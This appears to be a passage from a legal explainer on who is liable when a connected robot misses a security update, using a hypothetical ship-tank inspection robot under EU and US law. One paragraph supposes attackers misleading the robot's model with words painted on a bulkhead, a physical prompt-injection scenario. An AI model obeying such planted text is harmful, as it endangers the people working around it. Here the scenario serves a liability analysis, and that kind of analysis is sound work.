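Medical devices have the strictest update rules. Since 2023, anyone seeking approval for a device that can connect to the internet has needed a plan for handling security flaws after the sale. The maker must provide patches on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical flaws. The Food and Drug Administration counts even a USB port as a possible connection, so the rules still cover a pump that a hospital keeps offline.

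Other laws affect robots only indirectly. Federal agencies must follow security standards when they buy connected devices, which puts pressure on suppliers to meet them. California requires "reasonable" security features in connected devices but doesn't specify how long updates must continue.

For most other devices, the remaining protection is a lawsuit after somebody gets hurt. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, a seller may have to warn users about a danger it discovers after the sale if the risk is serious enough, the seller can identify the users, they probably don't know about the danger, and they could receive and act on a warning. But the seller is liable for failing to recall the product only if the government ordered a recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and did it carelessly.

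This could discourage a manufacturer from starting a recall it doubts it can finish. It also means that keeping no customer records might help a manufacturer in court, since it could say it had no way to identify its customers. A court might answer that a reasonable manufacturer would have kept records.

### A recall while the robot is at sea

Suppose the manufacturer sells the robot in the EU in 2028, and the ship leaves port on 1 March 2029 for 50 days. On 3 March the manufacturer discovers that the gas sensor reads low in the cold. It issues version 13 the same day and announces a recall. On 30 March the robot, still running version 12, enters a tank and sets off an explosion that injures a sailor.

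The manufacturer must compensate the sailor despite the recall. The sensor already read low in the cold when the robot was sold, so the robot was defective from the start and the sailor doesn't need to rely on the missing update. The manufacturer could argue that the fault was undiscoverable with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a test in a cold room would have revealed it. It also can't reduce the sailor's compensation by blaming the shipping company for not collecting the update, because the directive doesn't allow a deduction for a third party's fault. It could try to recover part of the money from the company afterwards.

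The ship's owner is in a weaker position. *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the directive covers injuries and damage to property with both private and professional uses. The directive doesn't cover property used only for business, such as a ballast tank, so the owner has to rely on its contract with the manufacturer, which may cap the amount it can recover.

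The case is harder if the robot was safe when the manufacturer sold it. Suppose in 2029 attackers invent a way to mislead the robot's model with words painted on a bulkhead, and the manufacturer publishes a fix on 3 March. The sailor's claim may depend on the missing update. The manufacturer will say that it supplied the fix and that installing it was beyond its control. The sailor's lawyer can reply that the manufacturer chose to build a robot that enters tanks for 50 days without checking for updates. No court has ruled on this under the directive, which doesn't yet cover any product.

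It is also unclear how much the manufacturer had to do after 3 March. It quickly put version 13 on a server, but the update couldn't reach the robot from there. A call to the ship's bridge probably could have reached the crew. If the manufacturer knew which ship the robot was on and didn't call, it would have a weak defence in a US court too, because a warning would have taken little effort and the crew could have acted on it at once.

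A court first has to decide whose law applies. The ship might be in international waters under Panama's flag, the injured sailor might be from the Philippines, and the robot's manufacturer might be in Germany. If the robot was sold in the EU, EU product rules apply to it, but that doesn't guarantee that an EU country's liability law will govern the sailor's claim.

### Could the manufacturer have prevented it?

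Manufacturers can reasonably argue that they can't be responsible for devices that owners keep offline. The shipping company chose the route, decided not to pay for a satellite link and told its engineer what to do in port. The Cyber Resilience Act lets users switch off automatic updates. If manufacturers had to pay whenever an owner missed an update, careful owners would pay higher prices to cover careless ones, and some manufacturers might refuse to sell to shipping companies.

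The manufacturer controls the design even when it can't reach the device. Before the sale, it could have given tank entries a 20-day lease. In the example, that lease would have run out on 21 March, nine days before the explosion, without any message reaching the ship. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to consider a product's surroundings and expected life when they assess security risks. A manufacturer that sells to cargo ships knows that its robots will spend weeks offline and has to plan for it.

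US law supports a similar argument. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A lease is a good candidate for such a design because it costs little and the technique is decades old.

Manufacturers can point out that expiry isn't yet standard practice. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that the IETF's model for firmware updates requires a sequence number but makes an expiry time optional. That expiry time applies to the update, not to a permission, so a manufacturer could follow the model and still sell a robot whose permissions never expire.

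A lease can also create legal problems. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect the availability of their essential functions, even after an incident, so a robot that shuts down completely because a renewal is late might break the rule. Someone who gets hurt because the robot stopped could also claim that the lease was the defect. Separate leases for each kind of action largely avoid both problems, since the gas alarm stays on after the lease for tank entries expires.

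The reply is therefore strongest for actions that could kill someone and that the owner can safely postpone. For a tank inspection, the manufacturer should have to explain why it left out an expiry date. It has a much better excuse for leaving one out of a heart-drug pump, which can't safely stop.

The directive doesn't let a manufacturer limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so a clause that makes the shipping company responsible for collecting every update doesn't bind the sailor. The clause can still decide which of the two companies ultimately bears the cost.
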